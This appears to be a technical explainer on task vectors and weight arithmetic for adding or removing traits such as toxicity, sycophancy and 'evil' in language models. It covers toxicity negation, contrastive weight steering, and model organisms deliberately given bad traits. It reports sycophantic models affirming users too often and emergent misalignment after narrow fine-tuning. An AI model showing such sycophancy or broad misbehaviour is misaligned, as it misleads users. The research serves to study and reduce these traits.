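# Weight arithmetic and task vectors for adding or removing behavioral traits in language models

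## What is a task vector, and what does it mean to add or subtract one?

Weight arithmetic changes how a trained neural network behaves by adding or subtracting sets of weights, with no further training. In language models, researchers use it to strengthen, weaken or transfer skills and behavioral traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user or refuse dangerous requests. A task vector is the list of changes that one round of training made to a model's weights. Researchers can scale this list, add it to another copy of the model or subtract it. The arithmetic is simple, but they have to test whether it changes the trait as intended, because the result depends on the trait, the model and how they built the vector.

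### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine this calculation. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. The weights are stored in matrices, or tables of numbers, with several in each layer of the network. The architecture specifies the number of layers, the shape of each matrix and how the pieces connect. While the model runs, each layer also produces intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the prompt while the weights stay fixed.

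A developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions or polite conversations. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as changing the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ through many small steps along the gradient (the direction in which the fit to the examples improves fastest). ΔΦ has one entry for every weight in the model, so each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 is as large as the original, about 350 gigabytes.

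Hence the appeal of the cheaper method that the paper introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The layer then computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that the developer picks in advance. B starts out as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, the two factors hold 262,144 numbers, where a full update would hold nearly 16.8 million. The trained factors, taken over all the matrices that have them, make up a LoRA adapter. With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

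### The definition, with three weights

Write θ_pre for all the weights before fine-tuning, as one long list, and θ_ft for the weights afterwards. The task vector τ is the difference, entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

To edit a model with weights θ, multiply τ by a number λ, the scaling coefficient, and add the result:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A negative λ subtracts the vector. For a LoRA fine-tune, τ is (α/r)BA in each matrix that has an adapter and zero everywhere else.

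Suppose a model has only three weights. They start at (1.0, 2.0, −0.5), and fine-tuning moves them to (1.4, 1.9, −0.5). The task vector is then τ = (0.4, −0.1, 0). Applying it to the starting weights with different coefficients gives these models:

| λ | Calculation | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0 + 0.4, 2.0 − 0.1, −0.5 + 0) | (1.4, 1.9, −0.5) |
| 0.5 | (1.0 + 0.2, 2.0 − 0.05, −0.5 + 0) | (1.2, 1.95, −0.5) |
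| −1 | (1.0 − 0.4, 2.0 + 0.1, −0.5 − 0) | (0.6, 2.1, −0.5) |

With λ = 1, the edit returns the fine-tuned model exactly, and with λ = 0.5 it gives the point halfway between the original and fine-tuned models. With λ = −1, it lowers the first weight below its starting value by the same amount that training raised it. No training run produced the resulting weights, (0.6, 2.1, −0.5). They are an extrapolation, as are the weights of any model with λ above 1.

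Researchers call subtraction for the purpose of weakening what fine-tuning taught "negation", as in an early experiment that subtracted a toxicity vector to make a language model less abusive. Calculus gives some reason to expect it to work, at least for small steps. Let L be the model's average error in predicting some kind of text, g the gradient of L at the starting weights and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how L curves. Then

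L(θ_pre + λτ) ≈ L(θ_pre) + λ g·τ + ½λ² τᵀHτ

Fine-tuning on abusive text lowers L for that text, so g·τ is negative if the step is small. Reversing the sign of λ reverses the sign of the term containing g·τ, which makes the model worse at predicting abuse and so less likely to write it. The last term keeps its sign because it depends on λ², so the model at λ = −1 is not an exact mirror image of the fine-tuned one. The last term also explains why a large enough move in either direction makes the model worse at ordinary text. Pretraining leaves the error on ordinary text near a low point, where the gradient is small and the curvature is mostly upward.

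Coefficients between 0 and 1 have better support than those outside that range. According to a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to lie in the same low-error region. Along the straight line between two such models, the error rises little or not at all above that of the worse model. This property, called linear mode connectivity, is defined only for the stretch between the two models. A point at λ = −1 lies on the same line but outside that stretch, so researchers have to test its quality separately. In practice, they try several coefficients on held-out examples and keep the best.

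The result also depends on which model is edited. Subtracting τ from the fine-tuned weights undoes the fine-tuning: (1.4, 1.9, −0.5) − (0.4, −0.1, 0) = (1.0, 2.0, −0.5). Subtracting it from the starting weights gives the extrapolated model in the last row of the table. τ can also be added to a third model. If someone else fine-tuned the same starting weights for another purpose and arrived at (1.1, 2.0, −0.2), adding τ gives (1.5, 1.9, −0.2), a model that may combine the effects of both fine-tunings. Combining the weights of several models in this way, without more training, is called model merging.

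A weight delta is the entry-by-entry difference between any two models of the same architecture, whether or not one was derived from the other. A task vector is one kind of weight delta. A safety vector is another, and it points from a less safe version of a model to a safer one. A contrastive weight vector is the difference between two fine-tunes with opposite aims. For example, *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, turns contrasting writing styles into an adjustable edit.

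### Why the models need a common ancestor

Adding weights entry by entry requires two lists of the same length in the same order, which rules out most pairs of models. A matrix with 4,096 columns can't be added to one with 2,048. Researchers who want to move a trained skill between architectures have to rebuild the change instead of copying it. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* by measuring how fine-tuning shifts one model's activations, then solving for weights that produce a similar shift in the other. When they transferred from a smaller image model to a larger one, the larger model's average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 73.9% to 84.5%. Fine-tuning the larger model directly gives 94.6%, so the transfer recovered about half of the gain from fine-tuning.

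Two networks must have matching shapes for a task vector to transfer between them, but that is normally not enough. The order of the hidden units (the separate slots that carry intermediate numbers) within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. Song and Zheng calculate that a simple network with L hidden layers of n units has (n!)^L orderings that all compute the same function. Two networks trained from different random weights will have unrelated orderings. A feature in unit 12 of one may be in unit 700 of the other, and a task vector from the first then changes the wrong units in the second. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and leaves each unit in its role.

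In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) took two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, fine-tuned the first to classify satellite photographs and added its task vector to the second. The second model's accuracy barely changed, from 49.41% to 49.58%, whereas fine-tuning it directly gave 98.70%. Accuracy rose to 61.94% when they kept only the task vector's entries whose sign agreed with the second model's own gradients, which they estimated from one labeled image per class.

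The same happened in text models. Adding task vectors from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5 lowered the average score over five language tasks from 43.51% to 42.12%, while direct fine-tuning reached 89.40%. But FLAN-T5 had also gone through instruction tuning (training to follow written requests), and its effect is hard to separate from that of ancestry, so the image result is better evidence that a shared architecture alone does not make a task vector portable.

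### Adding LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters call for some care, because the file on disk holds B and A while the task vector is their product. The tempting shortcut is to average the B matrices of two adapters, average the A matrices, and call the result a merged adapter. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, work out what this does. With weight λ on the first adapter and 1 − λ on the second, the product of the averaged factors is

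λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The first two terms have the wrong coefficients. The last consists of cross terms, which multiply one adapter's B by the other's A, and neither training run produced these products.

An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows the error in averaging the adapters' factors separately. If the first adapter has B = 2 and A = 3, its update is 6. If the second has B = 4 and A = 1, its update is 4. The average of the updates is 5, but averaging the factors gives 3 × 2 = 6. The result also depends on how training happened to split the product between B and A. The first adapter would behave identically with B = 1 and A = 6, but the averaged factors would then give 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, for any invertible r-by-r matrix g, the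 factors Bg⁻¹ and gA have the same product as B and A.

Multiplying both of an adapter's factors, B and A, by −1 leaves the model unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. To subtract the adapter, one flips the sign of either one factor or the scale α.

The safe procedure is to multiply out each BA and add the results. An equivalent method keeps the compact format by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices vertically, with the weights and scales multiplied into B. The product of these two larger matrices is exactly the weighted sum, but the merged adapter has a higher rank. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) merges image-model adapters of rank 64 this way, and in a check of three layers, the result differed from the true sum by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on merging models to suit individual users, averages the factors A and B separately unless it states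 otherwise, and distinguishes this from averaging the full matrices. Averaging the factors may still give a usable model, but it does not produce a sum of task vectors, so results from one method may not hold for the other.

### Steering, and the traits in question

The main alternative to editing weights is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write the step as h + αv, where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength (unrelated to LoRA's α). Researchers typically get v by averaging the model's activations on examples of the wanted behavior. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, computed as the mean activation over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses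 that do not.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Some researchers also count flattery and excessive validation. Under that broader definition, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did.

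Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. The usual example is a model that is fine-tuned on insecure code and then gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehavior as broad but uneven across test questions.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study that trait. Because they know which trait they added, they can check whether an auditing method finds it or whether a training procedure makes it stronger or weaker. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms to test a training procedure in this way.

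### Building a model organism by arithmetic

Fine-tuning alone can produce a model organism, and weight arithmetic still requires it, because getting a task vector means training at least one model. A single fine-tune gives one strength of the trait, but once researchers have the task vector, they can change λ to make a series of models ranging from barely to grossly sycophantic.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, also scale the task vector to keep the organism realistic. They mix the base model and the trained one as W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_target, with q between 0 and 1. This is the task-vector edit with λ = q, and for a LoRA adapter it means multiplying the α setting by q. They worry that training for a single trait often damages the rest of the model, so that tests on it reveal little about normal models. In one pair of organisms, both showed the planted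 behavior about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. In a public collection they re-examined, the organisms' scores for the naturalness of their written reasoning averaged only 46.7% of the base model's. Lowering q brings the organism closer to the base model but also weakens the planted trait, so the researcher has to find a value that keeps enough of both the trait and the base model's normal behavior. Coefficients above 1 or below 0 move away from both the base and trained models, which presumably makes damage more of a concern.

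Anyone who has kept τ and λ can also easily reverse an edit by subtracting λτ, which recovers the earlier weights apart from small rounding errors. Hu and colleagues proposed switching a deployed model between tasks this way, by subtracting one BA and adding another. A researcher studying a trait can therefore compare the same model with and without it, and the two versions differ only in what the vector changed.

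Editing the weights produces an ordinary model. Once the update (α/r)BA is added to the original weights W₀, the model has as many weights as before and runs at the same speed. It loads in standard software, unlike a steered model, which needs extra code during every run. Another team can therefore run its usual tests on the edited model without knowing how it was made.

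## Does subtracting a trained trait remove it?

Researchers mostly use negation to reduce a trait the model picked up in pretraining. They fine-tune a copy of the model to show the trait strongly, then subtract the copy's task vector from the original. In most published tests this weakens the trait, but the damage to the rest of the model varies widely, and there is little evidence that subtraction erases the trait.

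### The toxicity experiment of 2022

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors and ran the toxicity experiment that later work builds on in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2. They had the edited model continue the words "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic texts.

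To check for side effects, they measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
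| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The last three rows are controls. The random vector has the same magnitude as the task vector in every layer but points in an arbitrary direction. It left toxicity at 4.8%, so reducing GPT-2 Large's toxicity depends on the vector's direction, not only its size.

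Gradient ascent reverses training, changing the weights to raise the model's error on toxic comments. It brought toxic texts down to zero by destroying the model, whose perplexity rose above ten billion and whose output became noise. A low toxicity score therefore means little without a measure of fluency. The comparison with subtraction is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent, however, because the full weight change was applied. When Ilharco and colleagues moved image models only part of the way toward their gradient-ascent versions, they got a better trade-off than with subtraction.

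Fine-tuning on comments with a toxicity score below 0.2 also reduced toxic output, but it left 18 toxic texts in 1,000, compared with 8 after subtraction, and perplexity was slightly worse. This suggests that subtraction works better than training on clean comments, although chance could explain part of the ten-text gap.

The effect was smaller in smaller models. Subtraction cut toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The rate in the small model was 3.2% with the random vector, so 1,000 samples are hardly enough to distinguish the task vector's effect from noise. Even GPT-2 Large produced a good deal of toxic text on the harder part of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies.

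### The same edit on image models

The image experiments in the same paper have more targets and larger effects. Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text labels, and fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as reading digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Subtracting each task vector from the largest version, ViT-L/14, lowered average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general object-recognition test used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.6 points, but lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%.

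Results varied widely around the average. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, while accuracy on a set of everyday scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. One predictor of the drop was how much fine-tuning had raised accuracy, with larger gains followed by larger drops. When the model was already good at a task, fine-tuning added little, and the task vector presumably gave a less clear direction. Ilharco and colleagues note the limitation that behaviors the model already shows strongly are harder to subtract. This is a problem for safety work, because strongly misbehaving models most need the edit.

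### Larger language models

GPT-2 Large is small by current standards, and results on later models are mixed. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmful data, then subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model, did not remove all of the model's harmful knowledge.

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. They measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that includes implicit hate speech. Four control tests covered mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages.

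| LLaMA-2-7B | ToxiGen (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | Control average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the vector's unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

(The last row has two control averages because there were two toxic task vectors, one for each dataset.)

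The plain task vector cut toxicity by two-thirds on RealToxicityPrompts but barely reduced it on ToxiGen. It also lowered the reasoning score from 39.0 to 30.1 and general knowledge from 41.7 to 37.8, although mathematics held steady. The refined edit in the last row was much better at both reducing ToxiGen toxicity and preserving capabilities. The paper reports 47% less toxicity on ToxiGen for this edit, but the drop is 47 percentage points, which is 59% of the starting score of 79.1.

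Plain subtraction worked better in newer models. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, used it as a baseline for their own method and tested three traits: evil, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy. They prompted each model to show the trait, and another language model scored the answers for it from 0 to 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtraction lowered the score for evil from 95.4 to 8.6, for hallucination from 97.5 to 26.0 and for sycophancy from 92.1 to 32.3. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.5 points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, evil fell from 69.9 to 24.5, hallucination from 79.9 to 33.7 and sycophancy from 64.7 to 10.5.

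These results are compatible with the LLaMA-2 ones because the task was different. Without the eliciting prompt, the same Llama model scored 0 for evil and 3.6 for sycophancy, so the edit made the model less likely to act out these traits when prompted to. That is useful, but it may well be easier than removing a habit the model shows unprompted.

### What comes out along with the trait

The damage to control tasks has a fairly simple explanation. Fine-tuning lowers the error on everything the examples have in common, and toxic comments have much more in common than toxicity. They are informal and argumentative, they are about the length of a comment, and they return to the same subjects. Loosely,

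τ ≈ τ_trait + τ_style + τ_format + τ_domain

where the terms on the right stand for the changes that teach each of these things. Nobody can read them off the weights, since training delivers only the sum. Subtracting τ subtracts all of them, and the model gets worse at informal argument as well as at abuse.

A control test can detect this damage only if it covers the abilities that were lost. Wikipedia articles are very different from online comments, so the small rise in GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-103 is weak evidence about whether the edited model could still write a heated but civil comment. The LLaMA-2 controls are broader, which may partly explain why they revealed damage.

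Subtraction also removes some content that resembles the target. In an experiment in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the small language model Phi-1.5 on the first Harry Potter book and subtracted the task vector. The model also got worse at reproducing the second book, while its performance dropped less on a less related text. This spillover is useful for removing all knowledge of the series, but it would be a defect if subtracting sycophancy also reduced ordinary politeness.

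*Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task vector leaves the error on other tasks nearly unchanged if the cosines between the task vectors are close to 0 and fine-tuning moved the weights only a little. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues had found that vectors for different image tasks are close to perpendicular, with the largest cosines between related tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition.

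However, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the average cosine between task vectors did not predict which other skills a model kept after one was subtracted. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, they subtracted single skills from a model that controls a robot arm, then had the edited model attempt every skill.

One remedy is a contrastive weight vector, the difference between two opposite fine-tunes, which largely cancels any style, format and domain they share. Damirchi and colleagues instead look for what existing fine-tunes have in common.

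### Splitting a task vector into shared and unique parts

The idea is that anything a toxic fine-tune has in common with fine-tunes on unrelated subjects can't be toxicity. The comparison pool was public fine-tunes of LLaMA-2-7B on subjects such as physics problems, clinical notes and the Roman Empire, plus several general chat and instruction-following models.

The calculation runs separately for each weight matrix. Let W₁ be the toxic task vector's update to one matrix and W₂ another fine-tune's update to the same matrix. Each update can change the layer's output only in the directions its columns span. The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors U for those directions, and the matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto them.

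Now multiply the two projections, P₁P₂. A direction that both updates can reach passes through unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. A direction that only one of them can reach, at right angles to everything the other can reach, has eigenvalue 0. For directions that nearly line up, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of up to about 23 degrees. With the shared directions as the columns of a matrix Z, the split is

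W_shared = ZZᵀW₁ and W_unique = W₁ − W_shared

Suppose a layer has three outputs, and the toxic update can change outputs 1 and 2 while the physics update can change outputs 1 and 3. Then P₁P₂ has a 1 in the first diagonal position and zeros everywhere else, because output 1 is the only one both updates can change. The edit subtracts the toxic update's effect on output 2 but keeps its effect on output 1.

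As the researchers subtracted more, control scores fell slowly when the pool included all the fine-tunes and fastest when it included only two chat models. If they set the threshold too high, nearly aligned directions counted as unique, and strong subtraction sharply lowered control scores. At 0.8, some toxic directions counted as shared, so more toxicity remained.

These checks support the explanation that the shared part causes the damage. The main comparison is less well controlled, because Damirchi and colleagues took their baseline results from an earlier paper on a rival method, Model Surgery. The plain and refined vectors may therefore differ in training as well as in the decomposition. Model Surgery, which edits selected rows of the weight matrices, came close to the refined edit, with 39.9 on ToxiGen, 5.2 on RealToxicityPrompts and a control average of 34.9. The method also defines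 "unique" relative to the pool, which included an uncensored chat model. If that model's task vector contained some toxicity, the method would have treated it as shared and left it in place.

### How far to subtract

Every result so far depends on the strength of the edit, set by the scaling coefficient λ. In the GPT-2 experiment, Ilharco and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The rise in perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9 was therefore the most they had decided beforehand to allow, and the finding is how much toxicity fell within that limit. For image models, they chose the largest strength that kept at least 95% of the control accuracy.

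A sweep on image models in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), where the edit came from a different model than the one it changed, shows why the budget matters:

| Strength | Points lost on the target task | Points lost on CIFAR-100 | Points lost on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 35.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

CIFAR-100 is a second general image test. Doubling the subtraction strength raised the benefit by half and roughly quadrupled the harm, which is close to the increase expected from the λ² term in the error. Past a strength of 1, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell in parallel, so subtracting more only made the model worse in general.

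Combining several edits can also sharply increase the damage. In Perin and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1, subtracting the vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy one at a time lowered the school mathematics score by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points. Subtracting all three together lowered it from 77.1 to 32.9. However, they used the strengths that worked best for adding each trait, with the sign reversed, rather than tuning them for subtraction.

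Tuning the subtraction strength helps spare other skills, but it can make the edit look more selective than it is. For one robot skill, Wang and colleagues found that strengths of 0.75 and 1 both suppressed the target completely, while success on three other skills averaged about 75% at the lower strength and 38% at the higher. They then chose a strength for each of the five skills that they could suppress selectively, and tested the edited models from new starting positions. Success on the target skills stayed at zero, but the other skills kept on average only 52% of their normal success rate, ranging from 78% for the best edit to 4% for the worst. Of the remaining five skills, three were not suppressed at the standard strength of 1, and subtracting either of the other two disabled every other skill as well. At a strength of 1.5, the robot failed at everything.

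The result of subtraction also depends on the fine-tuning run. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) fine-tuned image models on the same data with different training settings, such as the learning rate. They found that after subtraction, accuracy on the task they wanted the model to forget varied by up to 15 points. Each run also needed its own subtraction strength, λ, so trying 20 strengths for each of 10 to 30 runs takes 200 to 600 evaluations.

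They average the task vectors from all the runs, but keep only the entries whose sign is the same in every run and set the others to zero. If one run gives (0.4, −0.1, 0) and another gives (0.2, 0.3, 0), the merged vector is (0.3, 0, 0). The reasoning is that the data push a weight in the same direction every time, while incidental differences between runs can push it either way. Only 5 to 10% of the entries survived, and subtracting the merged vector caused more forgetting than subtracting a single-run vector did, for the same loss of performance elsewhere.

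### Training vectors that subtract cleanly

Other researchers change the fine-tuning so that the task vector interferes less. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, update only the 1 to 10% of weights that matter least and freeze the rest.

For a small edit τ to the weights, the model's output on an input x changes by roughly τ·∇f(x), where ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The edit has little effect on other tasks if this product is near zero on their inputs. Checking that directly requires data from every other task, but the researchers found that the least sensitive weights are largely the same across tasks, so data from one task is enough to find them. A task vector that changes only those weights should disturb other tasks very little, while many small effects can still add up on the target task.

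They measured how far subtraction could lower accuracy on the target task while the model kept at least 95% of its control accuracy:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sparse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (images) | 65.5% | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| T5-Small (text) | 55.7% | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| T5-Large (text) | 51.7% | 41.5% | 37.2% |

On images, the sparse vector removed clearly more and left ImageNet accuracy slightly higher, at 73.6% against 72.7%. An older technique, which trains a linear approximation of the network, reached nearly the same 10.9%, but each training step took about five times as long. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes another approach, a training penalty that pushes task vectors toward right angles. Adding this penalty to one fine-tuning method lowered target accuracy in ViT-L/14 by a further 10.2 points.

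The gains on text were much smaller. Every method that Iurada and colleagues tried on T5, an older Google language model, left most of the original accuracy intact, and the results fell within a fairly narrow range. They conclude that language tasks are inherently harder to negate than image tasks. These tasks had right and wrong answers, so the result may not carry over to traits such as toxicity, but it is a reason not to expect results as strong as the image ones from a language model.

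### Suppression or removal

A model can score low after subtraction and still have the ability. In the 2022 digit experiment, the edited CLIP model was right 2.7% of the time, whereas a model that could no longer tell the ten digits apart would be right about 10% of the time. To do that much worse than guessing, the edited model must still have responded to which digit was in the picture and then chosen a wrong label.

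Retraining gives a more direct test, because a model that has lost a skill should take about as long to relearn it as it took to learn it the first time. Wang and colleagues retrained one suppressed robot skill, and it came back quickly. They interpret this as masking and do not claim that the model had unlearned the skill. The result covers only one skill in a robot model, but it is consistent with the 2024 work, in which harmful knowledge survived negation. Subtraction has also failed to remove emergent misalignment.

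## Why subtract two opposite fine-tunes instead of using one?

A task vector for sycophancy also carries the tone, format and subject matter of its training examples. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed contrastive weight steering in November 2025 to remove these side effects. The method trains a second model on the opposite trait with otherwise similar examples, then subtracts one fine-tune from the other to cancel the changes they share. Some safety vectors come from a similar contrast.

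### Building the vector

Fierro and Roger start with a set of simple questions and two system prompts (a system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer puts ahead of a conversation). One prompt asks the model to show the trait, and the other asks for its opposite. The model answers the questions under each prompt. Fierro and Roger then delete the prompts and fine-tune two LoRA adapters from the same starting weights θ₀, one on the answers that show the trait and one on the opposite answers. They stop training where the error on held-out answers is lowest. This gives two models, θ₊ and θ₋, and the contrastive weight vector is

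w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding λw to θ₀, or to another model fine-tuned from θ₀, should strengthen the trait, and a negative λ should weaken it.

Training with the prompts left in would change almost nothing, because the model already gives these answers when prompted. Once the prompts are deleted, the model can learn to flatter in reply to a plain question only through a change in its weights. The model also wrote both sets of answers itself, which should limit how much new wording the fine-tunes pick up.

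Fierro and Roger deliberately used narrow training data. They expect that people may one day be able to judge an AI's behavior only in situations much simpler than the ones it works in, so they wanted to know how far a vector trained on simple questions would generalize. They report that it often generalizes further than activation steering does.

### What cancels

Write τ₊ = θ₊ − θ₀ and τ₋ = θ₋ − θ₀ for the two task vectors. The starting weights cancel, so w = τ₊ − τ₋. Now suppose that both runs teach the same style, format and subject matter, s, and push the trait by the same amount, t, in opposite directions:

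τ₊ = s + t and τ₋ = s − t

w = (s + t) − (s − t) = 2t

The shared part is gone and the trait part has doubled. Here is the same calculation for a model with three weights, where s = (0.3, 0.1, 0) and t = (0, 0.2, −0.1):

| Model | Formula | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | θ₀ | (1.0, 2.0, −0.5) |
| Trait fine-tune, θ₊ | θ₀ + s + t | (1.3, 2.3, −0.6) |
| Opposite fine-tune, θ₋ | θ₀ + s − t | (1.3, 1.9, −0.4) |
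| θ₀ + w | θ₀ + 2t | (1.0, 2.4, −0.7) |
| θ₀ + ½w | θ₀ + t | (1.0, 2.2, −0.6) |

Adding w to the base model gives θ₀ + w = θ₊ − τ₋, which is the trait fine-tune with the opposite fine-tune's changes subtracted. Compared with θ₊, this model lacks s and has twice as much of t. The two would be equal only if the opposite run had changed nothing, because w must be added to θ₋ to give θ₊.

Any two vectors can be written as s + t and s − t, where s is their average and t is half their difference, so writing two fine-tunes this way doesn't guarantee that t contains only the trait. If the sycophantic answers are consistently longer than the blunt ones, the difference in length is part of t, and the subtraction doubles it along with the sycophancy. A good contrast therefore needs two sets of answers that differ in little besides the trait. The pool of fine-tunes that Damirchi and colleagues used needs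 no opposite, but it matches less closely.

The two runs may also push the trait by different amounts. An ordinary chat model is already not evil, so fine-tuning it on kind answers makes it only slightly kinder. In that case τ₋ is close to s and w is close to t, and the opposite run mainly controls for everything else in the data. A coefficient of 1 can therefore change different traits by quite different amounts.

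### When the two runs do not match

In practice, the shared parts will differ. With s₊ for the first run and s₋ for the second,

w = 2t + (s₊ − s₋)

In the example, if the second run had learned s₋ = (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), then w would be (0.1, 0.4, −0.3) instead of (0, 0.4, −0.2). If s₊ and s₋ pointed in unrelated directions, nothing would cancel, and their difference would be about 1.4 times as long as either.

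This is a realistic worry for LoRA. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), a paper on running many adapters at once, compares updates from two independent runs on similar sets of school mathematics problems and finds a cosine near zero in every layer. One likely reason is that LoRA initializes the factor A randomly. If A changes little during training, each run's update is limited to the directions set by its own A, and two small random sets of directions in a large matrix barely overlap. Starting both adapters from the same random values and training them on the questions in the same order should make their updates more similar.

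Even with no overlap in the weights, though, the effects on the model's output can still cancel. For a small edit, the output on an input x changes by about

w·∇f(x) = τ₊·∇f(x) − τ₋·∇f(x)

with ∇f(x) again standing for the output's sensitivity to each weight. Suppose that raising either of two weights makes answers longer, and that the first run raised one of them while the second run raised the other. The two updates are perpendicular, yet adding the first and subtracting the second leaves the length of answers unchanged. This holds only while the edit is small, so at larger coefficients the leftover (s₊ − s₋) can still damage the model.

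### Style arithmetic

Wang and colleagues had already used the same difference for writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic*, published earlier in 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the same instructions in contrasting styles, such as concise and verbose or polite and rude, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on each set. Their basic edit starts from one of the two fine-tunes:

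θ₋ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋) = θ₀ + s + (2λ − 1)t

This keeps s. At λ = 0 it gives the concise model, at λ = 1 the verbose one, and at λ = ½ one that gives medium-length answers and has still learned to do the task. They need s because θ₀ is a pretrained model that has not learned to follow instructions. Fierro and Roger can discard s because they edit models that can already answer.

Wang and colleagues varied λ from −0.5 to 1.5 and found that the style changed in nearly the straight line that the algebra predicts. Averaged over seven combinations of task and style, the normalized squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0128 when they trained a new model on a mixture of the two data sets for each setting. Quality changed gradually, even when λ was outside the range from 0 to 1.

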